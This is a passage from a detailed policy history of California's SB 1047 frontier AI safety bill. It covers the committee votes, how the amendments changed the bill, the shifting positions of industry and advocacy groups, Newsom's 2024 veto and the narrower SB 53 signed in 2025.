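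Wiener "fundamentally" disagreed that the bill favored large companies. He told senators that Chamber of Progress represented some of the biggest technology companies in the world, while "an awful lot of startups" supported the bill. The group's membership is a fair reason to doubt that the bill favored large companies, since companies rarely pay to fight rules that protect them from competitors. But neither the membership nor Wiener's estimate that training a covered model cost more than $100 million in 2024 rebuts Miers's point about falling costs.

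Neither of them mentioned the bill's partial answer, which would have let a developer make a positive safety determination by comparing its model with a stronger one that already had a determination. This would have helped companies behind the leaders, but only after a leader had obtained a determination.

Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute, which it expected to advance innovation and speed up the development of applications. But it opposed the bill because it thought the other provisions outweighed that benefit.

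### The vote

Senator Aisha Wahab, who had worked in technology, called the bill a starting point and moved to advance it. The committee voted eight to none in favor while Umberg was out of the room, and he later added a ninth vote. All nine senators who voted for it were Democrats, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The two Republicans, Roger Niello and Scott Wilk, did not vote. Wilk was presiding at the time and gave no reason.

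Dave Min voted yes but doubted that California could enforce the bill well. He had worked in banking, where he said state regulators were often less capable than federal ones, partly because states paid less. He feared that companies would treat compliance as a formality, then tell Congress that California's law was strong enough to make a federal one unnecessary. Wiener answered that the state would not have to license or approve models. This would have reduced the state's work, but it would still have needed experts to judge developers' safety claims. Min urged him to limit the bill to what the state could do well. Umberg, who also had the budget in mind, wanted to phase in the bill's requirements after January 1, 2025. Wiener was open to that as long as safety testing began quickly.

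Niello told Wiener that he respected the effort but said, "I haven't gotten to yes yet." He mainly doubted that California could prevent the harms if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. He declined to vote no because the state's example might guide others. Wiener replied that he would welcome a treaty among the major countries, but that California could start because so much AI development was happening there.

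## How the lists and arguments changed from April to the veto

At the April 2 hearing, Thomas Umberg listed his concerns about the bill and said Wiener had committed to resolving all of them. Wiener confirmed this, according to the CalMatters transcript. Umberg mainly asked for phased start dates, an adjustable computing threshold, a clearer "reasonable cause" standard, limits on joint liability and consistent treatment of good-faith errors. The version the Legislature sent to the governor in August addressed all five.

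As Wiener had wanted, the duty to write a safety protocol would have applied without delay, but audits would have begun in 2026, and civil penalties for developers' safety violations would have covered only violations from that year on. A state agency would have revised the computing threshold by January 2027 and annually after that. Wiener removed the "reasonable cause" test for lawsuits, and the March wording that the Attorney General "shall" sue became "may" sue. Joint liability remained only for affiliated companies that had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid paying. The two conflicting clauses on good-faith errors were removed in June, along with the safety exemption they belonged to. Wiener also added punitive damages, which Umberg had raised and no opponent had wanted.

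### The spring amendments

By June 5, Wiener had dropped the performance test, which the industry coalition and the Senate committee's staff had both found unclear. The bill now covered only models that both used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. The cost condition addressed a concern raised by Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress, who had warned in April that startups would soon reach the threshold. It excluded models that had become cheap to train.

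Removing the performance test also made the bill easier to attack from the other side, because a model's capability no longer affected whether the bill applied to it.

The bill met little resistance in the Senate. LegiScan's *Votes* shows no votes against it in any Senate committee and a 32–1 vote on the floor on May 21.

### June: the exemption goes and audits arrive

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) heard the bill on June 18 and rewrote much of it. Its staff quoted CalChamber's complaint that developers faced "a perpetual catch-22" because they had to judge a model before training it. Senate staff had answered in April that CalChamber misread the bill. Assembly staff largely sided with CalChamber and called it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists".

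The committee responded by abolishing the exemption that developers could claim by showing that a model was safe. Staff added that if models above the threshold were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them. The committee had accepted CalChamber's argument, but the change made the bill stricter, at least in this respect. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol and assess the risks, even if the model was plainly harmless.

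The second objection the committee took up was to the full shutdown requirement. CalChamber had written that Wiener's spring attempt to narrow it was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. The committee limited the requirement to derivative models that the developer controlled, and staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". A company that published its model's weights would not have to be able to shut down copies that others controlled.

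Other June changes made the bill tougher. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. In April, the Future of Life Institute had asked for mandatory audits. The committee also closed a loophole that could have let a developer copy its own model to other hardware and call the copy an exempt derivative.

Staff were less confident about fine-tuning. The committee made the original developer responsible for modified versions of its model unless someone else had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to reach the main threshold. Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. They cited leaked figures indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly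 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount, could start to change a model's behavior. These figures are better evidence for the coalition's April complaint about liability for other people's modifications than anything in its own letter.

### Who joined and who left by June

| | April 2 | June 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support | 41 | 39 |
| Support if amended | None listed | 2 |
| Opposition | 9 | 19 |
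| Oppose unless amended | None listed | 2 |

The three new supporters were SEIU California (the state council of a large service workers' union), the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University. Five April supporters were no longer listed: the Iron Workers' district council, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity, Imbue and the Future of Life Institute. Their absence does not show that they had changed their minds, and the Iron Workers and the Future of Life Institute supported Wiener's next AI bill in 2025. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it.

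All nine April opponents remained, and ten organizations joined them. Some of the newcomers had an obvious interest in technology, such as the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Others had no visible connection to frontier models, including associations for fuel retailers, land title companies and businesses that supply traffic barricades. They had probably signed CalChamber's coalition letter, so the doubling of the list reflects CalChamber's reach among California businesses more than new objections. BSA, a software industry group, and California Life Sciences opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it.

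The supporters also had a joint letter, which Assembly staff quoted. It came from "a coalition of labs, startups, and other entities" that included The Future Society. This suggests that many of the smaller supporters on the list did not write separately.

The public argument also spread beyond these lists. By July, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were prominent critics, according to Fortune (2024). Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed a list of supporters tied to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, as "EA just doing EA things". In August, CalChamber publicized opposition from academic AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California, and from Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Wiener could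 less easily dismiss these opponents as the voice of big technology companies.

### August: perjury, the Division and reasonable care

Wiener announced his last major amendments on August 15. Nathan Calvin, who had testified for the bill in April, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the perjury clause, which had survived the June rewrite. A senior officer would instead sign an ordinary statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General. Existing law on filing false documents with public agencies would still apply.

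Wiener also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill in response to complaints about bureaucracy. The amended bill gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The state would still have issued guidance, so the change did not resolve the coalition's worry about conflict with federal standards.

The change to the standard of care probably mattered most to developers. The summer versions required them to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. In August this became a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, which means acting as a sensible person would have in the same position. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar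 companies. A careful developer could have met this standard even if its model later caused a disaster.

The final text also contained no ban on starting to train a model. Developers still had to plan their testing before training, but they could wait to record the specific tests and results as long as they did so before release. These changes removed most of what remained of the catch-22.

Enforcement weakened in one way the coalition had not stressed in April. Developers now faced civil penalties for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. Audits, however, moved up from 2028 to 2026 and became annual, although developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate to release a model.

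Wiener also narrowed responsibility for modified models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer, and the original developer would be responsible only for harms that its model caused or "materially enabled". But the definition of a derivative model was badly drafted. Read literally, it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have left out the cheap modifications that worried both sides. The original developer's testing procedure still had to address those modifications.

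Wiener deleted the pricing rules after startups and larger companies complained of unintended consequences. This removed much of what Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, had argued for. CalCompute remained, but only as a plan that depended on future funding.

### The developers take positions

Meta, which releases its main models openly, wrote to Wiener in June to warn that the bill would discourage open release. KQED reported that Anthropic asked for amendments in July. It wanted the state to focus on penalties after a catastrophe instead of policing developers' plans in advance, and it wanted the Frontier Model Division removed.

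The August amendments gave Anthropic part of what it had asked for. On August 21 the company wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" (quoted in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*). The wording was cautious, but the letter was the first evidence from a company expecting to be covered that it could comply. This made the opponents' claim that the requirements were technically infeasible harder to defend.

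OpenAI opposed the bill the same week, mainly because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier AI. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That was a good answer to anyone who cited OpenAI as proof that the duties were unworkable, but it did not address the objection to state regulation, which would apply even to a well-written state law. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, suggested asking, as a test, whether OpenAI would support the same duties in a federal law.

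By then both companies belonged to TechNet, one of the nine original opponents. One wrote to the governor cautiously supporting the bill and the other opposed it, so TechNet's position did not reliably indicate its members' views.

The sponsors also changed their emphasis. In April, the Center for AI Safety opened its case with researchers' warnings about extinction. Calvin later told KQED that people did not need to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible to support the bill. He pointed to hackers and foreign states using AI to take down critical infrastructure, which was closer to the harms the bill defined.

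### What the opponents kept

CalChamber's coalition sent legislators a *Floor Alert* (2024) on August 23, after the last amendments. The alert acknowledged two changes, on perjury and the timing of training, but said most of the coalition's core concerns remained.

| Objection in April | What changed | Coalition's position on August 23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must judge a model before training it | The June committee abolished the exemption; Wiener moved the record of specific tests to before release | Acknowledged the change |
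| Perjury for false certificates | Wiener replaced them with unsworn statements | Acknowledged the change |
| Liability for other people's misuse | Wiener adopted reasonable care and excluded harms the model did not materially enable | Kept the objection |
| Full shutdown | The duty now covered only models the developer controlled | Kept the objection |
| Unclear performance test | Wiener substituted a $100 million cost test | Objected to using cost and computation instead of capability |
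| Cloud companies must predict customers' plans | They had to ask about training, no longer about deployment | Kept the objection and quoted the old wording |
| Conflict with federal work | Wiener abolished the Division and added guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute | Kept the objection |

Some of the coalition's claims no longer matched the bill's text. The coalition wrote that developers would be "automatically liable" for harm from products built on their models, even if they had done nothing wrong. Under the August bill, liability depended on the developer's own breach of duty. The coalition also complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but these could have qualified only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

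Its example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data was more serious. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot supervise how others use them, so reasonable care might require it not to publish them. The coalition asked whether a developer could ever reasonably proceed without eliminating every possibility of harm. It could, because reasonable care does not require certainty, but nobody could say in advance how much remaining risk a court would accept.

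On federal regulation, the coalition answered Wiener's remarks about a gridlocked Congress by pointing to new draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and quoting Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". TechNet made its arguments through the coalition and was still on the opposition list in June.

Chamber of Progress changed its arguments the least. In June, Assembly staff quoted the same passage from the group that Senate staff had quoted in April, about special treatment for the largest companies' models. The group later added other people's criticisms on a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. One came from Answer.AI co-founder Jeremy Howard, who feared that the bill would hinder California's lead in AI. His co-founder Eric Ries had welcomed the bill in February. OpenAI's opposition weakened the claim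 that the bill would protect the largest developers, since OpenAI was one of them.

### The final votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. Wiener's office reported votes of 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48–16 and 30–9. The difference is probably because legislators may add or change votes after a roll call if the outcome stays the same. By either count, nine senators voted against the bill, up from one in May, even though the August version was milder in most respects.

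Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he objected first to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this focus "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The coalition had made nearly the same point when it warned about small malicious models in its April letter, and had repeated it in August.

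Newsom's argument supports adding a second rule for small, dangerous models, but it does not show that the largest models need no rule. The amendments had widened the gap in the bill's coverage of small models by removing the performance test, which the coalition had attacked as too uncertain. By August, the coalition was criticizing the bill for ignoring capability. The state could have lowered the computing threshold starting in 2027, but only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million cost test.

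Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored how people used a model. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive. CalChamber had similarly complained in June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Regulating applications suits harms such as a biased hiring decision, which depend on where someone uses a model, but it is less suited to the harms the bill targeted, because a general-purpose model released for harmless office work might also help someone attack a power grid.

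Newsom accepted only part of the coalition's case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He wanted any such law to rest on more evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations.

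### The same organizations on SB 53

Newsom then appointed a working group on frontier AI, and Wiener used its June 2025 report to shape a narrower bill, SB 53. The bill required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but did not set a standard of care or require audits. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a new group, the Secure AI Project. Eleven of the 41 supporters of SB 1047 in April 2024 were on SB 53's support list in September 2025. Anthropic was also on the list, and contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Roger Niello, the Republican who hadn't "gotten to yes" on SB 1047, voted for an early version of SB 53 in committee, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year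 after the veto.

Five of the nine original opponents took positions on SB 53. Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. CalChamber, TechNet and the computer association wrote jointly that, "consistent with our position in SB 1047", small companies could also build risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They again wanted the original developer not to be responsible for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. Their argument about company size applied more directly to SB 53, which reserved its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trained an equally powerful model would have had to report serious incidents and publish only basic information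 about the model.
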